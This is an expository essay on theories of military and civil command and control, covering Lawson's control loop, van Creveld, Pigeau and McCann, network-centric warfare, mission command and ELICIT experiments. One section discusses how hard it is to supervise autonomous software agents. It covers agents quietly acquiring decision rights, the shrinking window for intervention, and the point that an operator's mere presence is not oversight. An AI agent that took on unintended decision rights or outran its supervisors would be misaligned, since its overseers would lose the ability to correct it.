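# Organisation, procedure and technology in the human control of complex systems

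## Command, control and the means of exercising them

Command and control is the direction of people and equipment towards a purpose by someone with the authority to direct them. The term is military (abbreviated C2), but air traffic centres, power companies and fire brigades do the same kind of work under other names. In each, a few people are responsible for a system too large or too fast for one person to run by hand. They depend on other people, on rules written in advance, and on machines.

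Command is setting the purpose of an operation, starting, changing or stopping it, and answering for the result. Control is the structures and processes through which people carry out a command, monitor its progress and correct it. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) illustrates the difference with the regulation of a room's temperature. Whoever picks the temperature exercises command. Control consists of choosing the temperatures at which the heater and air conditioner switch on and off, so that the room stays near the chosen one. A thermostat can do the switching, but a person has to decide how warm the room should be.

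People exercise control through organisation, procedures and technology. Organisation is who holds which role, who may decide what, who reports to whom, and how many people and how much time a task gets. A procedure is a rule or sequence of steps fixed in advance. Technology is the equipment and software used for control, including sensors, displays, radios, automation and built-in limits.

When six fire crews attend a warehouse fire at night, the officer in charge exercises command by deciding that they will get everyone out and protect the flats next door, even if they have to let the warehouse burn. Command also includes ordering everybody to pull back later and answering to an inquiry a year afterwards. The officer cannot see most of the fire, so the organisation puts one colleague in charge of the crews at the front and another in charge of those at the back. The officer talks to these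 two and hardly ever to individual firefighters. Under the procedure for entering the building, someone at the door records who went in, when, and with how much air, and calls them out at a set pressure whatever they are doing. The technology includes radios, thermal cameras and an alarm that sounds when a firefighter stops moving.

Suppose one crew stays inside too long and a firefighter is hurt. A pressure gauge may have stuck. The person at the door may have had forty names to track, or the crews may have become used to ignoring the first recall. The officer in charge may have been slow to see that the roof was giving way. An inquiry would probably find that all of these contributed, and would have to decide how much each one did.

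### The American definition

The US military's definition of C2 is the usual starting point. NIST's *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency, reproduces it from Joint Publication 1-02, the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. C2 is "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces that superiors have placed under that commander, in order to accomplish a mission. The commander does this through "an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities, and procedures". (By 2014 the dictionary's editors had cut the sentence with the list, though writers on the subject still use it.)

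The list names five factors without ranking them, so it does not show whether a better radio makes up for a worse staff. The definition refers to organisation only through the word "arrangement". Orr (1983), in *Combat Operations C3I*, a study of American air and land warfare, objected that the definition leaves open what the commander is trying to get the forces to do and how the commander should use the listed means to achieve it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, find the same openness useful. Since the definition does not fix who performs each function, an analyst can describe a machine taking one over without first settling whether military doctrine allows it.

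Other definitions emphasise one element over the rest. The entry for *command and control system* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian language database, lists equipment, methods and procedures "and, if necessary, personnel". It defines the system rather than the activity, so the comparison is rough, but an investigator who began from it would look for the fault in the equipment first. The Pentagon's dictionary also had separate entries for the two words, which the US Marine Corps manual *MCDP 6* quotes as "the traditional view". Command there is lawful authority over subordinates by rank or assignment, and it includes responsibility for their health, welfare, morale and discipline. Control is "physical or psychological pressures" exerted to make an agent or group respond as directed. This is much narrower than the sense of control in the heated room because it leaves out watching and correcting. The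 manual's notes refer to Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the founding book on self-correcting systems, for control as feedback.

Researchers also disagree about what matters in command and control. In *Review of Command and Control Models and Theory*, Crumley and Sherman (1990) reviewed 66 reports and papers for the US Army, mostly from 1975 to 1988. They quote an earlier reviewer who found that some writers stressed technology, others deplored the fixation with technology and wanted attention to leadership, and others simply described the procedures of one command post. Their own reading supported this, and they thought authors tended to define command and control in whatever way best justified the work they were doing.

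### Lawson's control loop

In 1981, J. S. Lawson of the US Naval Electronic Systems Command described command and control as a loop of five steps to explain how the means of exercising it work together. Others have cited his explanation ever since.

1. *Sense.* Gather signals from the environment. In war this is the work of radars, forward observers and photo reconnaissance; at the warehouse, of cameras and the crews' own eyes.
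2. *Process.* Work out what the signals mean, with the help of outside knowledge. Smoke pushing out under the eaves becomes a report that the fire is in the roof space.
3. *Compare.* Set the reported state of things against a desired state, which comes from outside the loop.
4. *Decide.* Choose what would move the actual state towards the desired one.
5. *Act.* Carry it out. This changes the environment, and the sensing starts again.

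Control loops are layered across levels of command. Crumley and Sherman explain that a superior can order a particular action, or can set the desired state and leave subordinates to reach it with a loop of their own. The officer at the back of the warehouse, for example, is told to keep the fire off the flats and decides alone how to use the hoses. Crumley and Sherman preferred Lawson's model to a more detailed one that an expert panel drew up in 1985 because the panel's model did not spell out the exchanges between levels.

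The loop works best on something like the heated room, where Alberts and Hayes can write it as an equation:

T(t) = T(t − Δt) + δ(t − Δt)

The temperature now, T(t), is the temperature a moment ago plus the change since then, δ. That change depends on the power of the heater and cooler, the temperature of the room, and conditions inside and out. Given this relationship and a pair of switching points, we can calculate how much time the room will spend within, say, two degrees of its target, and what would happen in a colder winter.

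No such equation exists for a war or a warehouse fire. In the RAND study *Command Concepts*, Builder, Bankes and Nordin (1999) remark that Lawson's diagram would fit a thermostat just as well as an industrial plant. They object that it turns the commander into someone who reacts to signals and never anticipates. Their objection concerns the diagram's assumptions that somebody can measure the state of the system and that the goal stays the same while the loop runs.

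The heated room shows how easily these can fail. If the target is the comfort of the people in it, no generally accepted sensor exists. Alberts and Hayes suggest measuring things that affect comfort, such as humidity, watching for sweat and chattering teeth, or asking. If the occupants control the heating themselves, they may work against each other and then have to agree on a target. Alberts and Hayes think their basic model can handle all this with a few more variables. Perhaps it can, but by then most of the difficulty lies in agreeing on the target, which the loop takes as given. Lawson's diagram likewise includes a desired state but no step for choosing it, although at the warehouse the most important decision of the night is to give up the building and save the flats.

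In a later version of the model, Lawson allowed projections of the future only inside the deciding step, because he feared the system would otherwise become unstable. Orr doubted that this was practical, because the forces' future positions may matter more than their current ones. A fire officer who places crews according to where the fire is now will often find them in the wrong place ten minutes later.

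Still, the loop is a good way to look for faults. A crew can come to harm because nobody saw the fire, because someone misread what they saw, or because the right order went out too late, and each failure needs a different remedy. Accident researchers later extended the idea to whole industries, using the term "control structure" for a system of loops that includes regulators and managers as well as operators.

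### Supervising a software agent

A software agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step. For Richard and colleagues, its distinguishing feature is that the operator supplies the objective but not the method. An agent consists of a model that interprets inputs and chooses actions, together with memory, a set of tools and a program that calls the model repeatedly. If asked how to move a customer database to a new server, a chatbot will print instructions, whereas an agent will log in, copy the files, try another way if it hits an error, and report back. It may also delegate parts of the task to other agents. Armed forces have begun to use agents in C2 itself. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

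A person who supervises an agent resembles a commander in some ways, starting with how they delegate. In mission command, as *MCDP 6* describes it, seniors assign a mission, explain the intent behind it and leave subordinates as free as possible to choose how to do it. They supervise closely and in person only in exceptional cases, and the higher their level, the more general their supervision. A person who types a goal into an agent and leaves it to work is delegating in roughly this way.

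The information is also second-hand. A supervisor reads logs and summaries, much as the fire officer listens to the radio. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses its own sources is already making decisions, because its choice determines what information the commander can reason with. It has acquired decision rights, meaning the authority to make a given kind of decision, quite possibly without anyone intending to grant them.

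When agents delegate to other agents, activity speeds up and the time between a failure and its consequences shrinks. That time limits the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a harmful action to the point when nobody can prevent it. Richard and colleagues add that opaque and changing behaviour erodes the operator's understanding of the system while the load of supervision grows. They conclude that an operator's presence alone does not amount to oversight. They reason from the properties of agents and the assumptions behind existing test methods, and acknowledge that they ran no experiments to check this reasoning.

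Supervising an agent differs from commanding a subordinate in accountability. An officer who lets a lieutenant choose the method can question the lieutenant afterwards, and the lieutenant knows this beforehand. Rank, discipline and career prospects back every order, and the commander has a duty of care towards the person receiving it. A supervisor can switch an agent off or take away its tools but cannot hold it to account, so the people who deployed or built it have to answer for everything it did. Mission command depends on trust, which the prospect of being held to account helps to maintain. Alberts and Hayes also include inspiring and motivating subordinates among the functions of command, and this has no obvious counterpart in supervising an agent.

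Agents also behave inconsistently, which makes past experience with them a poor guide. An agent that keeps a memory may behave differently from one week to the next though nobody has changed it on purpose. Small variations also add up along a chain of steps, so the same starting instructions can lead to quite different results. Human subordinates change too, but their commander usually has some idea why.

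### Whether anyone can test the answer

The inquiry into the warehouse fire faced the question of how much people, organisation, procedure and technology each contribute when control succeeds or fails, and whether anyone can test the answer. The same question arises wherever people command complex systems. The historian Martin van Creveld puts organisation ahead of technology, while the Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann start from the human will of the commander.

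Alberts and Hayes would judge command and control by how well people perform its functions, such as making the intent clear, assigning roles, setting rules and noticing when the situation has changed. They reject judging it by who won, with good reason. Defining the mission is itself part of command, so a commander who picks an easy one will score well. A well-run force can also lose to a stronger enemy, and an incompetent one can win. Rating the functions directly is fairer to the commander, but the result then depends on who does the rating.

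In 1973 Olmstead and colleagues, whose work Crumley and Sherman review, rated military staffs on seven processes, including sensing, communicating and decision making. The overall score correlated at 0.93 with the quality of the staff's decisions, and so accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation. In 1978 a second study rated eleven brigade command groups in computer-assisted map exercises and compared the ratings with the outcome of the battle. The correlations were lower, at 0.63 and 0.67, or about 42 per cent of the variation. Crumley and Sherman attribute the drop partly to looser ratings, but more to the uncertainty created by an enemy who thinks and reacts.

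Even the high figure cannot show whether the skill of a staff's members, the way they divide the work or the drills they follow made the difference, because a rating of how well the staff communicates reflects all three. The two studies also measured different things, since only two of the fifteen processes in the 1978 version had appeared in the earlier one. Crumley and Sherman suspected that the choice of processes reflected the researchers' outlook more than any data. They judged in 1990 that no existing model of command and control was developed enough, or had enough data behind it, to predict anything.

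The testing has barely started for software agents. Richard and colleagues collected 240 documented practices for testing military AI and autonomous systems, and identified which of the underlying assumptions agents undermine. One assumption is that a human operator can act as an effective check on the system. They did not assess it, because that requires experiments on human operators, and because nobody can judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much or too little without first knowing how well the agent normally performs.

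## Theories of which factor matters most

Four members of the inquiry into the warehouse fire might each focus on a different factor. The first asks why the officer in charge had to know so much to keep the crews safe, and whether the brigade could have divided the work so that the officer needed to know less. The second asks what the plan was and whether the crews had understood it. The third asks who had the power to order the endangered crew out, and whether that person was prepared to answer for using it. The fourth is sure that the crew would have left in time if everybody on site had seen the same live picture of the fire.

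Military writers have argued each of these positions at length, and each leads to different advice about what to change before the next fire or war.

### Organising to need less information

In *Command in War* (1985), van Creveld followed armies from what he called the Stone Age of command to the American war in Vietnam, and reached a view close to the first questioner's. He treats the functions of command as permanent and the means of carrying them out as changeable. Roman's *The Command or Control Dilemma* (1997), a paper for the US Air War College, lists van Creveld's means as organisations, procedures and technical means, which together help to determine how much control a commander has.

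Van Creveld's central argument is that an organisation with less information than its task requires can either increase its capacity to process information or rearrange itself, and if necessary the task, so as to work with less. He thought no third response was conceivable, and he expected performance to drop in any organisation that did neither. The US Marine Corps printed the passage containing this argument at the start of *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of its manual *MCDP 6*.

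A fire officer with forty people in a burning building could ask for a tracker on every helmet and a colleague to watch the screen. Alternatively, the officer could give each crew its own door, its own part of the building and a fixed air pressure at which to leave, and would then no longer need to know where everybody was. In van Creveld's history, armies that reduced their need for information in this way either drilled their soldiers to move like machines or trained smaller units to handle parts of the battle on their own. He admired Napoleon's corps, large formations that could march and fight for a time without fresh orders, because they allowed an army to cope with slow messengers.

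On this reading, technology determines very little by itself. In *Command in War worth another look*, an American officer's account of rereading van Creveld's book before taking over a battalion, Archambault (2015) calls technology's role "essentially neutral". The commanders van Creveld studied did well or badly depending on how well they understood the limits of their equipment. More information also brings more specialists on to the staff, and a specialised staff tends to centralise information and decisions. Successful commanders resisted this tendency, then set up procedures to suit the organisation they had chosen.

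Van Creveld's chapter on Vietnam, "The Helicopter and the Computer", describes a company commander in a firefight on the ground while the battalion commander watches from a helicopter overhead. The brigade commander circles about a thousand feet higher, supervising the battalion commander, and the division commander watches the brigade commander from the next helicopter up. *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2002) quotes the passage as evidence that technology encourages senior officers to over-control. *Command, Control, and the Information Age of Military Operations* (Harrison, 1999) quotes a 1974 book by Maureen Mylander that describes the same habit. Generals tuned in to the radio frequencies of the fight, landed in the middle of it, directed artillery and won air medals. Mylander thought they behaved like emotionally involved participants when their job was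 to direct from a distance.

In van Creveld's terms, the helicopters increased the supply of information without reducing anyone's need for it. If anything, the need grew, because three senior officers now wanted details that only the company commander had needed before. Harrison found writers who already feared in 1908 that wireless would take away fleet commanders' independence, because orders could now reach them from far away.

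The weakness of van Creveld's argument is that all his cases come from land warfare, where people at the front have usually known more than people at the rear. In air warfare, people at the rear often know more. During the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell in the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia launched more than fifty rapid strikes, some within fifteen minutes of receiving the intelligence. The centre's staff knew more about those targets than any pilot. But the coalition had more aircraft in the air than approved targets, and pilots with bombs left over began asking ground troops on other frequencies whether they could use them. When the pilots called back for permission, the centre's staff mostly could not tell what the target was, so they had to refuse or take the word of the pilots and ground controllers. The better-informed party changed from one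 strike to the next, so a standing preference for deciding at the front would have been right for some strikes and wrong for others.

Harrison also points out that van Creveld calls the functions of command eternal but says nobody can lay down "master principles" for structuring command. Harrison suggests that van Creveld may have meant that the principles of command stay fixed while the methods of control vary. This reading makes him consistent, but it gives a commander no rule for choosing between processing more information and needing less.

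### The commander's idea of the operation

In *Command Concepts*, Builder, Bankes and Nordin argue that the qualities of commanders and their ideas matter more to a theory of command and control (C2) than the qualities of computers and communications. They complain that most C2 theories amount to organisation charts and wiring diagrams, which show commanders and the links that carry messages between them but don't help anyone judge whether the messages contain a good idea.

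A command concept is their term for a commander's vision of a coming operation, which guides the commander's decisions during it. An ideal concept covers the ground, the weather, the time the force needs to get ready, what each level of command has to achieve, and what the enemy is trying to do and able to do. It also includes the signs that would show it to be wrong, and a plan for that case. Each subordinate, down to the squad leader, forms a smaller concept that fits inside the one above.

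If they are right, a command system needs to carry far less information than its designers suppose. It has to give commanders what they need to form a concept, pass the concept down the chain faithfully, and quickly report back up if it fails. A count of the enemy's vehicles is worth sending only if it bears on the concept. Commanders like to hear that things are going to plan, but they have no reason to change anything until the concept has failed or somebody has a better one, so they need to hear, at a minimum, whatever undermines it. At the warehouse, "hold the flats and let the building go" is a concept. An officer at the back who understands it knows what to do if the radio fails, and knows to report heat in the wall next to the flats but not a collapsed loading bay.

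Builder and colleagues argue that, in the extreme case, if a commander's concept is far-sighted enough and subordinates fully understand it, the commander could leave the battlefield before the fighting starts without changing the result. Conversely, the more information a force needs during a battle, the more unsound, incomplete or badly explained its concept must have been. This second claim is more useful because an investigator could check it.

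Builder and colleagues applied their theory to six modern battles, asking whether each commander had a concept, whether it was sound and fully expressed, and whether the command system supported it. Midway, in June 1942, is one of two near-ideal cases. Admiral Chester Nimitz was in Hawaii while his fleet surprised and sank four Japanese carriers, so he relied on his subordinates to understand what he wanted. Builder and colleagues find that his concept was valid and completely expressed, and that his communications were adequate to support it.

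Market Garden, in September 1944, was Field Marshal Montgomery's attempt to seize a string of bridges in the Netherlands with airborne troops and drive a ground column across them. His subordinates knew what he intended, but the concept was unsound because he fitted the operation to the air forces he had available instead of first working out which forces it needed. He ignored correct intelligence, and his command system had no way of correcting the error. In Desert Storm, the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, General Schwarzkopf had a detailed and well-expressed concept. His command system alerted him to events that forced him to bring his plans forward.

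Six battles is a small sample, and Builder and colleagues picked them to illustrate different combinations of sound and unsound concepts with good and poor systems. Where they found no explicit concept, they inferred an ideal one from everything known about the battle. Anyone who does this already knows who won, which makes it easy to find a clear vision behind a victory. At Midway it is also hard to separate the vision from the information it was based on, since American codebreakers had learned where the Japanese meant to strike.

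Sedan fits the theory least well of the six cases. General Guderian's crossing of the Meuse there in May 1940 opened the way to the defeat of France. Yet Builder and colleagues class him among the commanders who had no clearly expressed concept and relied on doctrine and training. They add that his command system could not substitute for the strategic decisions that somebody had to make. That may be right, but a force that wins so much through doctrine and training supports van Creveld's view more than theirs. They said they only wanted to learn whether anything obvious in the history of modern war refuted the idea before they invested in more research, and they proposed interviewing living commanders next.

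A theory built on one commander's vision must also account for the size of modern headquarters. Anthony King's *Command in the Twenty-First Century*, the opening chapter of a book on generals, contrasts the Duke of Wellington's remark that Napoleon's presence on the field was worth forty thousand men with the view of Tony Zinni, a retired Marine general who had run US Central Command. Zinni argued in 2009 that nearly all organisations had become too complex for a single leader to direct, and wanted "participatory" leadership in place of the heroic kind. King notes, though, that the many critics of the generals in Iraq and Afghanistan all still thought command mattered, and attacked the generals because they believed it had been done badly.

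### Control in the service of command

In 1993 Pigeau and McCann, two scientists at a Canadian defence research institute, began studying what command and control meant. After a year of reading, interviews and conferences, they had found little agreement. NATO's definition of command used the word "control", its definition of control borrowed from the one for command, and its definition of command and control was a longer version of the one for control. Pigeau and McCann wrote new definitions. They defined control as the arrangements and routines that people in command create to make commanding possible and to keep risk in check, and command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission".

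Control in this sense includes nearly everything an army owns or writes down, such as weapons, sensors, doctrine, military law, rules of engagement and the chain of command. A thermostat's feedback loop is one small kind of control. Command is what people do when they invent these forms of control and change them when they stop working. Any control structure an army adopts rules out others that might have suited the problem better, and one function of command is to overcome that restriction.

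Their best argument for needing both comes from industrial disputes. An assembly line runs on checklists, forms and detailed rules, yet workers can obstruct production by "working to rule", which means doing exactly what the written rules require and nothing else. Output falls because workers normally solve hundreds of small problems that no written rule covers. During the dispute they can still solve these problems but no longer want to.

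Command therefore does not belong only to commanders. The earlier chapter *Redefining Command and Control* (2000) opens with several quotations about soldiers' initiative, including one on the Dieppe raid of 1942. With no sergeant or corporal leading, a Private Haggard took charge and, with a machine-gunner's help, organised an attack on a position held by about fifty enemy soldiers. Haggard was exercising command despite being only a private. A platoon commander who relays an order word for word is controlling, whereas one who adapts it to the situation first is commanding. The same person can do both within a minute, for example by deciding when to open fire, which is command, and then adjusting the aim after each shot, which is control.

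In Pigeau and McCann's model, how much command someone can exercise depends on their competency, authority and responsibility. Competency may be physical, intellectual, emotional or interpersonal, and they think armies put much less effort into developing the last two. The law assigns legal authority, while colleagues informally grant personal authority to someone they respect. Outward responsibility is a willingness to account to superiors and followers for the use of authority. A superior can list what an officer must account for, but outward responsibility does not exist until the officer accepts the list. Inward responsibility is the obligation a person feels towards the mission, and Pigeau and McCann regard it as the source of all the rest.

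For any given level of competency, authority and responsibility combine in four ways:

| Authority | Responsibility accepted | Kind of command | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Maximal (balanced) | A general who has full powers and answers for using them |
| Low | High | Ineffectual | General Dallaire in Rwanda |
| Low | Low | Minimal (balanced) | A new recruit |
| High | Low | Dangerous | An officer who abuses power; an automated weapon |

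Roméo Dallaire, who led the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda in 1994, felt deeply bound to act but lacked the power to do so. This mismatch puts a commander under great psychological strain. When the two are balanced, authority matches responsibility, and the right amount of both rises with competency. A recruit would be overwhelmed by a general's authority and responsibility, and a general would be bored and frustrated with a recruit's. Pigeau and McCann want armies to keep all their members close to this balance throughout their careers.

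Their warning about automation is that a single decision to automate can produce both unbalanced cases. An army that needs very fast reactions may let a system fire by itself. The system then has authority but cannot accept responsibility, which is dangerous command even if the system works well and nobody means any harm. The army will still expect the human commander to answer for whatever the system does, although that commander now has less authority over it, so the commander moves towards ineffectual command.

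The evidence for this model is thin. Pigeau and McCann had only begun collecting data to validate their ideas when they published them. The axes have no units, and they acknowledge that they divided each one into high and low arbitrarily. Their conclusion that command is "pre-eminent" and control should always be subordinate follows from their definition of command as the human creativity that makes and changes control, so it would hold whatever happened in any particular battle. A poor commander with excellent procedures may still beat a creative one with none, and the definitions don't help predict which will win. The model is better at describing a bad allocation of authority than at ranking the causes of success.

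### Whether only humans command

Pigeau and McCann base their account on what they call their fundamental assumption, that "only humans command". They argue that only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, only humans accept responsibility for success or failure, and only humans have the drive to turn satisfactory performance into outstanding performance. The first reason is about the ability to plan and the second is about the ability to answer for the result, and these need separate tests.

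The argument about planning rests on an empirical claim that is out of date. The Marine Corps made a similar claim in *Command and Control Theory* in the 1990s, describing judgement as a purely human skill that no one can reduce to rules and that no artificial intelligence of the time possessed. Both come from a time when most military software followed a programmer's step-by-step procedures. Software agents now choose their own method, and some already present options to American commanders. Pigeau and McCann's test is whether somebody interprets an order and alters it to suit the situation before passing it on. An agent that reworks its instructions and hands the new version to a second agent passes that test. The quality of its plans has to be measured task by task and does not follow from the definition of command.

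The argument about drive is harder to judge. Pigeau and McCann define will as "diligent purposefulness", and an agent that keeps working towards a goal through repeated errors seems to show something very similar. But they also want the person to reach the decision independently and keep to it despite opposition, and an agent's goal normally comes from whoever deployed it. They offer no way for an observer to distinguish will from behaviour that only resembles it.

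Responsibility is different because it does not depend on skill. Nobody can hold a software agent to account as a tribunal can an officer, however good the agent's plans become. If command includes answering for the result, the assumption is still true in a narrower form, because software can do much of the work of command but cannot hold a command.

The narrower form also makes the warning about automation more pressing. While machines plan badly, few armies will want to give them much authority, and the dangerous quadrant stays nearly empty. As machines plan better, the reasons for giving them authority grow stronger, but responsibility stays with the same people. Pigeau and McCann's remedy would be to ensure that anyone who has to answer for an automated system also has the power to limit it, stop it or refuse to use it.

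### Network-centric warfare

The theory that a single live picture matters most has had powerful supporters in the Pentagon. *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War* (Smith, 2010), a study by an Australian Army officer, traces the idea to a 1996 paper by Admiral William Owens on linking sensors and weapons into one "system of systems". Arthur Cebrowski, a US vice admiral, and John Garstka then introduced the term "network-centric warfare" in a 1998 article. By 2005 a Defense Department publication was presenting it as an emerging theory of war, with an impact as great as that of the military revolution in Napoleon's day.

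The theory is a chain of claims in which each depends on the one before:

1. Networking a force improves the sharing of information.
2. Sharing improves the quality of the information and gives everybody the same awareness of the situation, meaning what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.
3. Shared awareness lets units collaborate and coordinate with each other without waiting for orders, which the theorists call self-synchronisation, and speeds up command.
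4. These changes dramatically increase the effectiveness of the mission.

Some supporters of network-centric warfare concede that war will always be uncertain. They claim only that a networked force will understand the situation better than its enemy, and that this is enough for it to make better decisions. Alberts and Hayes went furthest in *Power to the Edge* (2003), which proposed moving important decisions from high headquarters to the people at the edge of the organisation. They wrote that a group with a mission needs command and control but not a single commander.

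The early steps are the easiest to test, and fighter aircraft are well suited to it. A 2005 RAND study compared fighters with and without Link 16, a data link through which aircraft exchange what their sensors detect. If the pilots and aircraft are otherwise alike, such a comparison isolates the effect of the equipment far better than any battle history could. But even a large advantage for the linked fighters would not show whether a whole army could replace its commanders with shared awareness, which is the boldest part of the theory. The comparison covers only a few aircraft in one engagement, and their pilots share training, procedures and a simple aim before they are linked.

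Better information also may not lead to better decisions. Roman separates a commander's cycle of gathering information from the cycle of deciding, and a network directly speeds up only the first. Some commanders learn a great deal and then delay the decision or get it wrong. Others choose well with poor information because of their training or temperament, though Roman expects even them to go wrong eventually if the information stays poor.

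Smith criticises network-centric writers for treating command as decision making and control, centred on information, and leaving out authority and leadership. He compared Frederick the Great, Napoleon and Eisenhower, whose commands were separated by several revolutions in warfare, to find which features of command had lasted. He identified nine "imperatives", including nerve, intellect, expertise, coherence and the individual. He argues that a theory that ignores these is a poor basis for redesigning an army.

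Smith acknowledges that Alberts and colleagues do mention inspiring and motivating people, and that they were following the American military's own habit of defining command in terms of planning, directing and coordinating. His argument has the same weakness as RAND's. He inferred the essence of command from three famous, successful commanders, and their success cannot show that a force without such a commander would lose. He does show that the theorists proposed to do away with the single commander before they had a full account of what a commander does. He thinks networks are obviously useful and warns only against optimising an army for them.

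Roman has the more practical worry that armies will use the links to do the opposite of what Alberts and Hayes hope. He thinks information technology tempts military organisations towards tighter central control and more rigid hierarchies. The American air force went to war in 1991 with a tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions, which ran to 5,000 pages and took 72 hours to prepare. General Merrill McPeak complained that "we have hitched our jets to a hot air balloon". Eight years later, during the air war over Kosovo, commanders had far better communications, and Harrison describes them discussing the choice of targets with the Pentagon and occasionally with the White House. Links that give a lieutenant the general's view of the battle can also let the general see what the lieutenant sees and use his rank to intervene.

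### Detailed command and mission command

Whether better communications centralise or decentralise decisions depends on how a force prefers to command. In *Command and Control Theory*, the Marine Corps says armies have responded to the uncertainty of war either by pursuing certainty or by learning to function without it. This distinction closely follows van Creveld's two responses to a shortage of information.

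An army that pursues certainty builds a powerful system to collect and process information, usually with a lot of technology. The Marine Corps calls the result detailed command and control. Information flows up the chain of command, and explicit orders that demand strict obedience flow down. Such a system reacts slowly, because reports have to reach the top before anybody can decide, and it copes badly when the enemy cuts the links between levels of command. Organisations whose members distrust each other tend towards it.

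Mission command and control reduces the certainty a force needs. Orders are as short as possible, and subordinates act on their knowledge of what the mission as a whole requires. Much of the coordination is implicit. People who have trained together and think alike can manage with few messages, so cutting the radio does less damage. But this approach requires good leaders at every level of the force, and producing them takes rigorous training and education.

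The Marine Corps prefers mission command chiefly because of speed. In its model, each side in a fight repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. This loop resembles Lawson's, except that the opponent is running one too. Each action changes the situation, so the slower side keeps responding to circumstances that have already passed and falls further behind with every turn. Sending reports up through several levels and waiting for a decision slows the loop.

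Reports also lose the observer's sense of how reliable the information is. A person who sees an event can judge how far to trust the impression, but someone who reads about it later cannot. The Marine Corps considers this especially dangerous when the information is displayed impressively. One old remedy is the "directed telescope", a trusted officer or a sensor that watches a selected event and reports straight to the commander. The Marine Corps manual recommends it as a supplement to normal reporting, but warns that commanders who misuse it will damage their subordinates' trust. The stacked helicopters over Vietnam served a similar purpose, except that the commanders watched events themselves.

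The two methods are ends of a scale, and the Marine Corps expects no commander to use either in its pure form. *Clarifying Command* (Friedman and Garard, 2020) describes the mixture using van Creveld's three types of command. In command by direction, the commander gives orders on the battlefield and has to make every decision personally. Command by planning relies on written orders prepared in advance, which tend to be inflexible. In command by influence, the commander selects and trains subordinates, explains the intent and trusts them to act, though they may let the commander down.

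Their example is John Paul Jones, the American naval captain of the Revolutionary War. In 1778 his superiors told him to distress the enemy in whatever manner he judged best. He chose to raid Whitehaven, an English harbour, and set fire to the ships there. The candles his crew had brought to light the fires went out, so they foraged for a flame, found some tar and carried on. His superiors could not have planned for the candles going out, and did not need to. Jones also used the other types. He planned his voyage in advance, and when he went to capture a local nobleman he took command of the boat and steered it up the channel himself, because he had grown up nearby and knew the water.

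The Marine Corps and Friedman and Garard base their case for mission command on history and on reasoning about uncertainty, without offering measurements. The advantage of mission command shrinks where there is little uncertainty or where a subordinate's mistake would be intolerable. The Marine Corps accepts that detailed command may suit procedural or technical tasks, and Friedman and Garard make an exception for nuclear weapons.

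## Organisation and the span of supervision

Detailed command and mission command differ mainly in who decides. Alberts and Hayes, in *Understanding Command and Control*, treat this as one of three dimensions in which organisations differ, a scheme they worked out with a NATO research group:

- *Decision rights:* who may decide what.
- *Interaction:* who deals with whom.
- *Information:* who knows what.

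Detailed command is close to one extreme on all three, and each unit learns only what headquarters thinks it needs. *Power to the Edge* describes the other extreme, the "edge" organisation, in which anyone can make decisions, contact anyone else and see everything. Command at the warehouse fire falls somewhere between, since the officer at the back has some decision rights but little idea what the crews at the front can see.

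The official chart may be a poor guide to who holds decision rights and information, because custom, training and personal contacts shift both away from where the rules put them. Alberts and Hayes want to describe how people really work. A single organisation may also work in several ways at once, for example with intelligence staff sharing ideas freely while supply staff follow a fixed chain of command. An arrangement that suited a crisis may not suit the war that follows.

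Alberts and Hayes expect the best arrangement to depend on the problem. They think central decisions suit slow-moving problems, such as trench warfare, and familiar ones, where people already know who needs which information. They expect central decisions to get in the way in fast-moving situations, such as those the Marine Corps faces. The gap between what an organisation knows and what it needs to know also matters. A terrorist group may need very little information and have all of it, while a coalition fighting insurgents with sophisticated weapons may have a great deal and still lack some of what it needs. An organisation can also wrongly believe that a problem is familiar, as the French army did in the 1930s when it built the Maginot Line to meet the German attack it expected.

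### Hierarchies and networks in the laboratory

In *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) compared the two extremes using a computer game called ELICIT. Seventeen players act as intelligence analysts and try to work out who is planning a terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. The software gives each player two clues at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, for a total of 68. Nobody can solve the plot from four clues, so the players have to share.

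In the hierarchy, one leader supervised four team leaders with three analysts each. One team worked on who, another on what, and so on, and only the overall leader could use the shared screens of all four teams. In the network, nobody had a rank and everybody could use every screen. Players in both could also send a single clue directly to anyone. The 68 participants, mostly postgraduate students with military or government service, formed four groups that played four games each. One group always played as a network and one always as a hierarchy. The other two played as both, in opposite orders.

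The networked players answered faster than the players in hierarchies. They averaged 0.47 on a scale where 1 is the fastest possible answer, compared with 0.33 for the hierarchies, or about 34 minutes compared with 44. Accuracy was 0.69 for the networked players and 0.66 for the hierarchies, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the gap in speed came from the two groups that played as both a hierarchy and a network. Leweling and Nissen let these players send each other cards at intervals with their current theory of the plot. In the network a card could go to anyone, but in the hierarchy it could go only to an immediate superior or subordinate. With the cards, the hierarchies were about 14 minutes slower. Without them the two forms were about equally fast, although this comparison is weaker because it is between different groups of people. Exchanging theories made the answers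 more accurate overall, and it did not slow the networked players. The hierarchy seems to have made little difference to speed until players had theories to exchange and the rules limited whom they could send them to.

Players with more years of work experience answered slightly faster and slightly less accurately, but experience accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in each measure. Previous intelligence work made no detectable difference. All the players were well educated, though, so the experiment could not show what happens when competence varies widely.

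The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats 210 individual answers as independent when they came from sixteen sessions in which players shared clues. The incentives also differed. A player in a hierarchy could earn individual credit only if the leader also solved the plot, and so had a reason to keep helping the leader before answering.

A bigger difficulty is that the two kinds of team may not have behaved very differently. In *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen collected ELICIT data from seven sites in five countries and mapped who had communicated with whom. Both the hierarchies and the networks came close to a star, in which information flows to a central point. At five of the seven sites, the networked teams were closer to a star than the hierarchies were.

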